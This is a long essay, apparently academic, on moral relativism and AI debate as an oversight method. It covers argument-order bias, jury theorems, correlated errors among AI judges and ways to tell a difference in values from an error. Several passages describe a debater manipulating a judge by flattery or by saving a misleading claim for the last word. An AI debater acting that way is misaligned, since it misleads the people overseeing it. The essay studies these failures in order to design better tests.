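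Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. J. Adam Carter argues in *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014) that faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its mind. Other disagreements sometimes do, so he suspects that relativists have preserved something other than disagreement. Palmira takes up Carter's argument in *Why Truth-Relativists Should Be Non-Conformists* (2014). As the title indicates, a relativist can accept that people need not give way to equally competent opponents. That seems right for Ben and Chloe if they have applied different standards correctly, because Chloe's verdict would then be no evidence that Ben had misapplied his.

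It is less clear why they should bother to argue. MacFarlane suggests that the discomfort of controversy pushes people to bring their standards closer together, which is often useful. Kölbel discusses another answer, from the philosopher Huw Price, who thinks that people argue because they assume one side must be wrong, and that this assumption helps them share reasons and catch mistakes. AI debate is supposed to work in the way Price describes. A debater who shows Chloe that she has overlooked something makes her verdict more accurate by the standards she started with, but one who changes those standards may win without correcting any error.

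### What relativism predicts about debates

If Ben and Chloe share standards that settle the question, a relativist should expect about as much agreement between them as a realist would. If their standards differ, they can disagree without either being mistaken, but only on questions where those standards lead to different answers.

We can make this prediction exact. Let s be the share of questions on which Ben's and Chloe's standards support different answers, and d the share on which their verdicts differ. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares on which Ben and Chloe misapply their own standards. On any question where neither makes a mistake, their verdicts differ only if their standards do. So d and s can come apart only on questions where at least one of them makes a mistake, which gives

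s − (e₁ + e₂) ≤ d ≤ s + (e₁ + e₂)

If two judges' standards support different verdicts on 20% of questions and each judge makes mistakes on 5%, they should disagree on between 10% and 30%. If they disagree on 45%, at least one of them is making mistakes on more than 5%. The same is true if they disagree on only 2%, because on most of the questions where their standards differ, at least one of them must be giving a verdict that their own standards don't support.

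For a realist, s is zero whenever there is one correct answer. It is also zero for an agent relativist when the question is about Ana, unless she accepts two conflicting moralities. In both cases, all of Ben and Chloe's disagreement counts as error.

A judge can also misapply a standard without disagreeing with anyone. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested sometimes changed their verdicts when they read the same story again. If such a model's standards stayed the same and allowed only one verdict, at least one of its verdicts was wrong, even under appraiser relativism.

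### How finely to divide the standards

On relativism, how much disagreement is possible without error depends on how many people share each set of standards. Suppose that eight judges, who form 28 pairs, read one debate. If standards are set by culture and all eight share a culture, every pair should agree. If they belong to two cultures with four judges each, only 12 pairs share standards, and the other 16 may differ without error. With four cultures of two judges each, only four pairs should agree. If each judge has individual standards, perhaps no pair has to agree.

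We could divide the standards further and give Ben one set in the morning and another in the afternoon. Then even if his morning and afternoon verdicts conflicted, neither would be mistaken, so anyone testing a protocol has to fix the standards without looking at the verdicts.

Dividing people by culture also has problems. Ben may belong to a profession that puts promises first and a church that puts charity first, so someone has to decide which group sets his standards. Harman's criminals also live in the same society as the people whose morality they reject. His argument divides people by the demands they accept or could rationally accept, so whether two people have the same standards need not depend on whether they share a society.

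David Wong restricts relativism in another way. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and the functions of morality rule some candidates out. One of those functions is to help people cooperate. A code that let people break promises whenever they liked would do this badly, because people couldn't rely on each other's promises. A code that ranks Ana's promise above famine relief and one that ranks it below could both satisfy these constraints. Wong could therefore accept both Ben's verdict and Chloe's while rejecting a coherent Caligula's.

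The table below shows when opposite verdicts can both be correct, assuming both judges understood the question the same way and the relevant standards settle it. For appraiser relativism, "correct" means correct by the standards of the judge who gave the verdict. On MacFarlane's version, no single assessor could accept both verdicts.

| View | What ought Ana to do? | What ought the judge to do in Ana's place? | Which policy should the hospice adopt? |
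|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | No | Only if Ben and Chloe differ in some way that matters morally | No |
| Humean constructivism | No, because Ana's standpoint settles it | Yes, if their standpoints support different answers | No, if the hospice has its own standpoint; otherwise only opposite votes by its members can both be right |
| Agent relativism | No, unless Ana accepts two conflicting moralities | Yes, if they or their groups have different standards | No, unless the hospice is subject to two conflicting codes |
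| Appraiser relativism | Yes, if the judges' standards differ | Yes, if the judges' standards differ | Yes, if the judges' standards differ, although the hospice can adopt only one policy |

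## Is it ever acceptable for the order of arguments to decide the verdict?

It is rarely acceptable for the order of arguments to decide the verdict if both orders contain the same arguments. Two judges with different standpoints can sometimes give opposite verdicts and both be right. But one judge who reads the same arguments in two orders has only one standpoint, unless the reading changes it.

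### Why order is not a reason

Suppose that two AI systems each write a case about Ana's promise without seeing the other's, and a coin toss decides which one Ben reads first. The argument against letting the coin decide his verdict doesn't depend on any one view of ethics:

1. The coin toss doesn't change any fact about Ana, her friend or the famine, including any moral fact.
2. It doesn't change what follows from Ana's standpoint, from the standpoint Ben already has, or from the standards of any group.
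3. Realists, constructivists and relativists all think that the correct answer depends only on things of these kinds.
4. So the correct answer is the same whichever case Ben reads first. If there is only one, and his verdict changes with the order, he is wrong at least once.

Probability theory supports the same answer. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff 2025) notes that Bayes' rule implies that the order of the evidence makes no difference to the conclusion. Say Ben starts with even odds that Ana ought to build the memorial. The case for the memorial multiplies those odds by 3, and the case for famine relief halves them. He ends at odds of 3:2, or a probability of 60%, in either order, because 3 × ½ equals ½ × 3.

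The order of events is sometimes evidence. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) discusses a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. The child learns something different from this than she would from a scowl followed by a laugh. Similarly, a debater who drops a claim as soon as the opponent challenges it reveals a weakness. But when a coin toss sets Ben's reading order, that order is not evidence about promises.

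### Order effects in trained philosophers

The order of arguments affects both AI judges and people with years of relevant training. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers who had hoped otherwise argued that experiments on untrained people show little about the judgment of experts.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman used three types of moral dilemma and found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. For a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to see whether anything would shrink the effect.

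Each participant rated two cases about a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

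When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Since the order was random, at least a fifth of the people who compared Push with Switch would probably have answered differently in the other order.

The order mainly affected people's ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Mihailov, who also studied this pair, calls Switch ambiguous because one causal path leads to the death and a partly separate one to the rescue. In Push, the death is part of the causal path to the rescue. Perhaps people who have just read Push pay more attention to the death in Switch.

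Order affected philosophers at least as much as other academics, and the effect was no smaller among those who already knew the cases, claimed expertise in them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally went from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% among other philosophers, though this difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much.

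The 2015 study replicated the earlier effect on judgments about cases, but not the effect on general principles. The principle at issue was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, too close to count as a difference. But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper test.

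These participants read short cases rather than debates. Horne and Livengood point out that order effects tend to be weaker with longer texts, and debate transcripts are long. The figures therefore don't predict how much argument order would sway a human debate judge, but they suggest that telling judges to think carefully won't be enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recommend looking instead at how choices are presented, or at training with feedback. Feedback usually needs an answer key, so the design of the protocol looks more promising for moral debates.

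### When a different order means different arguments

In a sequential debate, changing who speaks first also changes what each side says. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the second speaker's extra chance to reply. If each side speaks three times, the second speaker can answer three of the opponent's statements, and the first speaker only two.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits isolates this effect. Its judge doesn't know which pixels came first, so reading order cannot influence it. But Irving and colleagues found that with six pixels the honest player won 87.4% of games when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%. The second player can choose pixels in response to the first player's choices, and could copy any winning strategy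 the first player had by ignoring the opponent's latest move.

This justifies the judge's response, but not the protocol. If the last speaker finds a real flaw in the case for the memorial, Ben should take it seriously. But he may be hearing about the flaw only because a coin toss gave that side the last word, and he never hears the reply. If the question has one correct answer, at least one of two opposite verdicts is still wrong, whatever one's view of ethics.

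In the original description of debate, the last word shouldn't matter, because the debate continues until one side doesn't believe another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns. But a debate with a fixed number of rounds may stop while the losing side still has a good reply.

### When an earlier case is informative

Horne and Livengood divide order effects into two kinds. In an *updating effect*, people answer after each case, so their later answers can reflect what they learned from earlier cases. In a *genuine ordering effect*, people see everything before they answer, and the order still affects their answers. They argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to call a judgment unreliable, because the earlier case may be relevant to the later one.

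Suppose Ben first judges a debate about a widow who promised her dying husband never to sell their house but can no longer afford to heat it. He decides that she may sell, and realises that he doesn't regard deathbed promises as absolute. When he then judges Ana's case, he picks famine relief. If he had judged Ana's case first, he might have picked the memorial. A realist can say that the widow's case gave him evidence about promises, and a constructivist can say that it helped him see what his own standpoint implies.

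This exception is compatible with all the views, but it doesn't make both verdicts correct. If the widow's case showed Ben something true and relevant, his verdict on Ana would have been wrong without it. An experimenter can ask Ben for both verdicts again after he has judged both debates. If the difference between the two orders disappears, learning is a good explanation. If it remains, the order is still influencing him after he has all the information. The exception doesn't apply to the final verdict within a single debate, because Ben reads both sides before giving it.

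The philosophers rated each boxcar case as it came, so they might have learned something from the first, though specialists in ethics are unlikely to have learned much from a variation on one of the best-known examples in their field. The question about double effect is better evidence of a genuine ordering effect because it came after both cases, but its result is the one that didn't replicate.

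Horne and Livengood also warn that if we distrusted every judgment that order can influence, we would have to distrust memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning too. This is a good reason not to reject a debate protocol over a small effect. If changing the order of arguments flips a protocol's verdicts on 2% of questions, the protocol might still be useful, but at 40% it would be hard to defend.

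### Ties

If it is fine for Ana to do either, letting the order of arguments decide is no worse than tossing a coin. Realists can accept this when two options are equally good or can't be measured on a common scale. Street can accept it when an agent's values leave a conflict unresolved and only a radical choice remains. Relativists can accept it when the relevant standards don't settle the matter.

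However, the verdict must then mean only that Ben picked the memorial, not that Ana is obliged to build it. The order of arguments should also be random. If the memorial's defender always spoke last, every tie about a deathbed promise might go the same way, and a system trained on those verdicts could learn that such promises always take priority.

A reversal isn't enough to show a tie. An experimenter can check by asking judges how confident they are. If Ben says that the memorial is obviously right after hearing the arguments in one order, and that famine relief is obviously right after hearing them in the other, he isn't treating the question as a tie.

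### When reflection changes the judge

A more difficult exception is that the arguments may change Ben's values, and the change may depend on which he reads first. If he starts with the case for the memorial, he might decide that promises to the dead are as binding as any other, and then see the famine as a temptation to break one. If he starts with the famine, he might decide that the needs of the living come first, and never give the promise much weight. Either set of values could be coherent.

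People reach reflective equilibrium, as Freivogel (2023) explains in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, by adjusting their judgments and principles until they fit together. Critics such as Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue that the result depends on the path, either because of the order of the steps or because there is more than one way to resolve a conflict. For example, a person might start with three judgments:

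- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five.

The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one explains the first and third judgments but conflicts with the second. The person could give up that judgment or look for a different principle.

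Freivogel simulated such choices with a formula that scores each combination of judgments C and principles T against the initial judgments C₀:

Z = 0.55 · A(C, T) + 0.35 · S(T) + 0.10 · F(C, C₀)

A measures how well the principles account for the judgments, S how simple and wide-ranging the principles are, and F how close the judgments remain to the initial ones. In the trolley example, the simulated person adopts the principle and gives up the judgment about diverting the trolley.

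Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and tried two starting points for each. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, where the principles imply exactly the judgments the person holds and no other combination of principles and judgments scores higher. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to only one full equilibrium. The rest led to several, because the simulation sometimes reached a tie between two adjustments and could make either one.

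Different starting points had a larger effect. In 2,444 pairs of starting points, each start led to a single end point, but the two end points were the same in only 648 pairs (27%). Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, also found in a model that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria, even though each member reaches one.

These results make path-dependence plausible, but they don't measure the effect of reading order. Freivogel's simulated people consider all the available adjustments at each step instead of reading arguments one at a time. Real moral questions also involve far more than seven sentences, and Freivogel expects more sentences to produce more ties and more end points.

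A realist can accept that reflection works like this, but must add that at least one of the end points is wrong if they conflict and there is one correct answer. For Street and agent relativists, the effect on Ben is irrelevant when the question is about Ana, since reading a debate changes his values and not hers. But if the question is what Ben should do, a constructivist could say that he ends up with different reasons depending on the order of the arguments, and is right both times. Appraiser relativists can say the same about any moral question if they assess a verdict by the standards the judge had when giving it.

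### The standpoint before or after the debate

On Street's theory, what Ben has reason to do now depends on the values he has now. If the debate really changed those values, his new standpoint determines what he should do tomorrow.

But the new standpoint is a poor test of whether the debate worked. Suppose one debater flatters Ben until he cares deeply about monuments. The verdict "Build the memorial" might then follow from his values, in which case the manipulation would have made the verdict correct. Asking Ben whether he approves of the change wouldn't help much, because he would answer from his new values.

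A constructivist should therefore test the protocol against the standpoint Ben had before the debate, together with the facts and corrections the debate supplied. A debate can still change his mind under this test. If a debater shows Ben that he has never treated promises as absolute, Ben learns something about the values he already had. If he also valued being open to new ideas, his earlier standpoint could support some changes in his values, though probably not changes brought about by flattery.

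If Ben's earlier standpoint supports both of the paths that lead to opposite verdicts, it left the question open, and the order of the arguments decides it, much as in a tie. If his standpoint did settle the question, he reaches the wrong verdict in one of the two orders.

### Measuring position bias

Researchers can measure the effect of position without knowing which answer is correct. Suppose that answer A wins 64% of debates when its defender speaks last and 48% when its defender speaks first:

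average = (64 + 48) / 2 = 56%

position bias = (64 − 48) / 2 = 8 percentage points

A's share of wins is eight points above its average when its defender speaks last and eight points below when its defender speaks first. The other answer wins 52% of debates when its defender speaks last and 36% when its defender speaks first. If each order is equally common, the last speaker wins 58% of debates.

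Measuring this bias precisely takes many debates. With 100 independent debates in each order, the 95% margin of error is about seven points, so the true bias could be from about 1 to 15 points. With 1,000 in each order, the margin is about two points.

The average of 56% does not show how often individual verdicts change with the order. Suppose the judge reads every pair of cases once in each order. Since A wins 16 points more often when it comes last, the verdict must change for at least 16% of the pairs. It changes for exactly 16% if A wins 48% of the pairs in both orders, loses 36% in both, and wins the other 16% only when it comes last. But A could also win 12% in both orders, 52% only when last and 36% only when first. The average and the bias would be the same, but the verdict would change for 88% of the pairs. Researchers therefore need to report the share of pairs whose verdict changed.

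Some of these verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same. If the judge had a 64% chance of picking A in one order and a 48% chance in the other, in every case and independently each time, about 51% of verdicts would differ between the two orders. On average, 48% would differ between two runs in the same order, so only about 2.6 percentage points would be due to the order.

Averaging can also make a useless judge look balanced. Over both orders, a judge who always chooses the last speaker gives each answer exactly 50% of the wins, the same as a judge who thinks every question is a tie. And an average can't settle a single decision. If Ben picks the memorial in one order and famine relief in the other, Ana can't do half of each, so it would be better to report the debate as unresolved.

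### The 2018 remedies

Irving and colleagues expected that one speaking position might have an advantage. One of the three remedies they proposed is simultaneous debate, which gives both systems equal opportunities but may be noisier or harder to learn. Neither final statement gets a reply, so either side can save a misleading claim for the end. The judge still has to read one text first, so researchers should also test the reverse order.

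Another option is to hold two debates in which the systems exchange speaking positions, and have the judge decide which system did better overall. Each system then gets the last word once and can still reply to the other's latest point. However, the judge has twice as much to read and may be influenced by which debate comes first.

Irving and colleagues also suggest a handicap like *komi* in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving later. Suppose judges rate each side out of 100, and the same side scores six points higher on average when it speaks last. Taking three points from the last speaker and giving three to the first would remove the average difference. But they aren't sure how to get such scores from human judges, and suggest that win-or-lose verdicts could work if the verdicts are noisy enough compared with the advantage of speaking last. A single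 handicap would also be unfair in debates where speaking last made no difference, or where the last speaker won with an excellent rebuttal.

None of this shows whether the debate has gone on long enough. Researchers could test that by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If Ben's confidence in the memorial goes from 70% to 35%, then to 60% and 45%, the swings are getting smaller. If it keeps jumping between 70% and 30%, his verdict depends on when the debate stops. But he could also make up his mind after the first statement and never move, and researchers would detect that order effect only by trying the other order too.

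Asking judges for their opinions during a debate can also influence their verdict. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* models each question as a small experiment in which people reflect on their own beliefs, so answering one question can change their answer to the next. Some judges should therefore read the whole debate without interruption, to show whether the questions affected the verdict.

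## Does agreement among judges show that a debate protocol works?

Agreement alone shows very little about whether a debate protocol works. If each question has one correct answer, disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be overall, but judges who agree on every question could be right about all of them or none. If Humean constructivism or relativism is true, agreement can even be a bad sign, because judges with different values should sometimes reach different verdicts.

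Still, five judges who agree seem to count for more than one. A theorem from 1785 sets out conditions under which they do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for his result:

1. The judges are independent, so whether one is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right.
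2. The judges are competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right and it is above one half.

If both hold, a larger panel (with an odd number of judges, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the panel grows. For n judges who are each right with probability p,

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

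Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 such judges would be right about 2% of the time.

We can't tell from the votes alone whether a panel's judges are usually right or usually wrong. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund use the Condorcet jury theorem to infer voters' competence from how their votes split. On the theorem's assumptions, a 60–40 split among a large number of voters means that their average probability of being right is either 0.60 or 0.40. Similarly, if 80% of a large panel chose the memorial, the judges could be right 80% of the time or only 20%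 of the time.

### Judges who read the same transcript

Independence is also hard to achieve. Even if Ben and Chloe vote without talking to each other, their errors could be correlated because the same things influenced them both. In a debate, the most obvious shared influence is the transcript.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If one debater makes a bad argument for the memorial that would fool most readers, and we add a hundred judges, most of them will probably be fooled too.

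For example, suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four transcripts out of five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five such judges is right 79% of the time, and a majority of a thousand is right only about 80% of the time.

Judges can also influence one another directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a classic model with an "opinion leader" whom everyone else copies with some probability. Suppose four judges on a panel of five each copy the fifth judge half of the time and otherwise decide independently. The table compares the three panels.

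| Five judges, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | Judges are unanimous | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| One transcript in five is misleading | 79% | 30% | 89% |
| Four judges copy the fifth half of the time | 73% | 42% | 87% |

The copying panel is unanimous more than twice as often as the independent one, but its unanimous verdicts are wrong about nine times as often. Someone who chose the protocol whose judges agreed most often would pick the worst of the three.

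Discussion among judges may have a similar effect, as it did when some models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates conformed to the previous speaker. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a judge with a dominant tone or a well-structured argument can pull the others towards a conclusion that isn't robust. An argument made early and repeated may also anchor the rest of the discussion. But discussion also lets judges share information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that discussion usually improves people's judgments. An experimenter can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by recording each judge's verdict before the discussion starts.

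Running more debates might help with a misleading transcript, whereas having more judges read the same one doesn't. Several pairs of AI systems could each debate Ana's promise from scratch, with different judges reading each debate. This would help less if the same model wrote every transcript, because it might make the same bad argument each time.

### Shared errors among AI judges

AI judges often share more than the transcript they read, because they may have learned from similar text by similar methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists three known biases that could affect how judges read debates: favouring an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it. If all five judges favour longer answers, they will tend to agree whenever one side writes more.

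Researchers often express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the copying example ρ is 0.35, so the five judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine AI models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli treated the most common answer from the 100 people who labelled each pair as correct. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on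 fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on this task, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%.

More accurate AI judges can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made by running five small open models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated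 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. So when two strong models agree, each verdict is more likely to be right, but the second adds less evidence than it would if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues stress that a panel with a low effective number of independent judges can still be accurate. Their three strongest judges counted as only 1.4 independent ones, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges counted as 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time.

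Judges with a different design can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident mistakes, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Juries of these judges never reliably beat the most accurate single judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found that no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy in judging debates.

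Some evidence suggests that agreement can indicate correctness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested consensus among different models as a way of choosing between candidate solutions to problems with checkable answers. Consensus beat a single AI verifier on all seven benchmarks and raised accuracy on one from 30.0% to 56.7%. This may be partly because a hard mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes tend not to agree. In a debate between two answers, however, any two judges who are wrong give the same verdict.

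Panels could also be useful for moral debates even if they can't beat the best judge, because nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so using the panel was better than picking a judge at random.

Without a key, researchers also can't measure ρ on moral questions. They can count how often Ben and Chloe agree, but they can't tell how much of that agreement is shared error. Human judges may be more independent than AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI outputs to be more correlated than human ones because models share weights, data and training. They, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal,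 also warn that debate may lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

Kohli adds that when people read a sentence in different ways, their most common answer may reflect a preference rather than the correct reading. Some of the "errors" that the AI judges shared may therefore have been reasonable readings that differed from the most common one. This uncertainty is much greater for moral questions, where even a perfect judge might have values that most people don't share.

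### When agreement is a warning

On Street's theory, what Ben and Chloe should each do in Ana's place depends on their own values. Suppose that Ben's values seem to support the memorial and Chloe's seem to support famine relief, but after a debate they both choose famine relief. A realist might welcome their agreement, but a constructivist should ask how they reached it.

Perhaps their values were closer than they seemed. Ben says that promises come first, but he may always have made an exception when lives were at stake. An experimenter can check this before the debate by giving him cases in which keeping a deathbed promise means that one person dies, then ten, then a thousand. If he chooses to save the lives, the debate probably just helped him apply values he already had. Carro and colleagues recommend measuring judges' prior beliefs, but note that researchers don't agree on the best way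 to do it.

Or Ben may have learned a fact. If a debater shows him that the friend had planned to leave his savings to famine relief until a salesman talked him into a memorial, Ben might change his verdict without changing his values. To test this, the experimenter could tell Ben that the story about the salesman was false and ask for his verdict again. The experimenter could also give the fact, without the debate, to other people who share Ben's values and ask for their verdicts.

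If Ben has learned something general, such as how much good famine relief does, it should also affect his answers to related questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested this with factual claims by asking people about a different claim on the same topic as the debate they had read. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

Ben may have given in to a debater's clever argument because he could not answer it or felt ashamed to disagree, while everything he values still supports the memorial. His verdict would then be wrong on Street's view, even though Chloe agrees with it. To test this, the experimenter could ask him again a week later without showing him the transcript, and give him a similar case with different details, such as a promise to scatter an aunt's ashes abroad. If he goes back to putting promises first, the debate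 probably changed his answer without changing his values.

Ben might pass that last check because the debate permanently changed his values. In that case, his answers from before the debate are the only record of the standpoint he started with, so they are worth collecting even if nobody expects to need them.

Appraiser relativists have the same reason to be suspicious, and for them it also applies to the question of what Ana ought to do. If two judges' standards often support different answers but their verdicts hardly ever differ, at least one judge must be misapplying their own standards. A developer who rewarded a protocol for producing agreement would encourage this mistake.

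### What a majority verdict means

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's is that an objectively correct answer exists. A realist who accepts that there is a correct answer about Ana's promise can treat a 4–1 vote for famine relief as evidence of what she ought to do. The strength of that evidence depends on how competent the judges are and how much their errors overlap.

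Jury theorems don't require realism, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer only has to be independent of the group's size, discussion and vote, and a moral fact that a society has already constructed can meet that condition. So can an answer that depends on Ana's values, as in Street's theory, or on her standards or her group's, as in agent relativism. A majority verdict about her is then evidence of what those values or standards support. But if five judges who all put welfare first have to guess her values or the relevant standards, they may all agree on the wrong verdict.

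When the judges say what they themselves should do, each vote has its own standard of correctness, and the majority tends to pick what is correct for most of the panel. Suppose that three judges' values support the memorial, the other two judges' values support famine relief, and each judge has a 90% chance of getting their own case right. The memorial wins 78% of the time. With more judges and the same 60–40 split in values, it would win more reliably.

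This majority shows which standpoint is most common on the panel. If two people who put welfare first replaced two of the memorial's supporters, the result would probably be different, even though nothing about promises or famine had changed. Chloe also has no reason to change her mind because of the vote if she knows that the majority have different values from hers. For an appraiser relativist, the same is true of a vote about what Ana ought to do.

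A hospice might still want this information. If it has decided that its policy on deathbed promises should reflect its patients' values, it needs a representative sample, and it should ask patients how much they care as well as which side they favour. Otherwise, three people with a slight preference for keeping promises would outvote two who think keeping them would be terrible. It also has to tell patients whether to vote for the policy they think is right for everyone or the one they would want for themselves, because it can't tell from the ballots which question they answered.

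## How can a test separate a difference of standpoint from an error?

An experimenter can tell a difference of standpoint from an error by recording the judges' values before the debates and predicting where those values should lead to different verdicts. If judges then disagree on a question where their values support the same answer, somebody has probably made a mistake, even if relativism is true. Without such a record, a defender of the protocol can attribute almost any disagreement to a difference of standpoint.

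### The objection that no protocol could fail

Suppose a developer tests a debate protocol on a hundred moral questions, and two judges disagree on half of them. The developer replies that the judges have different values, so each verdict is correct from its own standpoint. He could say the same if they disagreed on ninety. If one judge changed sides on a second reading, he could say that her values had changed. No result would count against the protocol, so a good result is no evidence that it works.

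Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version of this worry. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p is the process, biases included, that turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some p would produce that behaviour from that R, so even perfect knowledge of what a person does cannot rule out any account of what they want.

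If Ben always picks the memorial, for example, his verdicts fit all of these descriptions:

- He puts promises first and judges well.
- He puts famine relief first and always picks the opposite of what his values support.
- He has no preference either way and picks memorials out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't settle which one is correct. Reversing both Ben's values and his reasoning turns the first description into the second and adds almost no complexity. The simplest descriptions also include ones like the third, where the person wants nothing and the planner just produces the behaviour, and these are simpler than a realistic account of someone's values and biases.

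They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's values or reasoning, which behaviour alone cannot supply. A debate experiment could assume that the answers people give to simple cases before hearing any arguments are a better guide to their values than their verdicts after a debate. This may be false of some judges, but if the experimenter adopts the assumption before seeing any verdicts, nobody can adjust it later to excuse those verdicts.

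### Recording values before the debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* both grouped judges by their factual beliefs before the debate. An experiment on moral debates could instead group judges by their general values and use these to predict specific verdicts. The second paper left out subjective questions because they have no answer key, but it describes plans to study them separately, with measures such as bias and fairness.

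A fairly short questionnaire might be enough to estimate someone's values. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed data from about 20,000 people who had judged things like faces, artworks and jokes. A statistical model could estimate a person's tastes from 10 to 20 judgments and predict their judgments of things they hadn't rated. With 20 ratings of facial attractiveness, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose modestly, from 0.590 using other people's average rating to 0.622 using the model. For artworks the gain was about three times as large. Moral values could be easier or harder to estimate than tastes.

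Higashi also studied how people differed. With faces, they mostly gave different weights to features that everyone valued in the same direction. With artworks, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole on abstract versus figurative art. Ben and Chloe could differ in either way. If Ben cares about both promises and lives but gives promises more weight, he should change his verdict when enough lives are at stake. If he thinks distant strangers have no claim on Ana at all, adding more of them won't change his verdict. This is another reason for the questionnaire to vary the stakes as well as ask which value comes first.

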